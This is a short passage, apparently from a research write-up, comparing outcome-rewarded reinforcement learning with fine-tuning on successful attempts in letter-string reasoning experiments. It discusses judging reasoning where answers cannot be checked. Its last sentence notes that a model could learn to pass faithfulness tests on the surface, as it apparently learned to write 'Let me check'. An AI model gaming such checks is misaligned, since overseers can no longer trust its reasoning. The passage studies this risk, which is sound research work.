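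Rewarding only results can make reasoning more valid. In the letter-string experiments, reinforcement learning kept invalid steps rare even though the reward did not check whether intermediate steps followed the rules. Invalid steps appeared more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so learning from the comparison made them less frequent. Fine-tuning only on successful attempts taught the model to copy the invalid steps in them.

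That worked because bad steps usually led to wrong answers, which a program could recognise. Moral judgements and advice often have no such result to check, so developers who want to influence the reasoning may have little to judge it by except how it reads. They can still test whether the reasoning is faithful, but they would have to keep at least some of these tests out of the reward, or the model could learn to pass them the same way it learned to write "Let me check".
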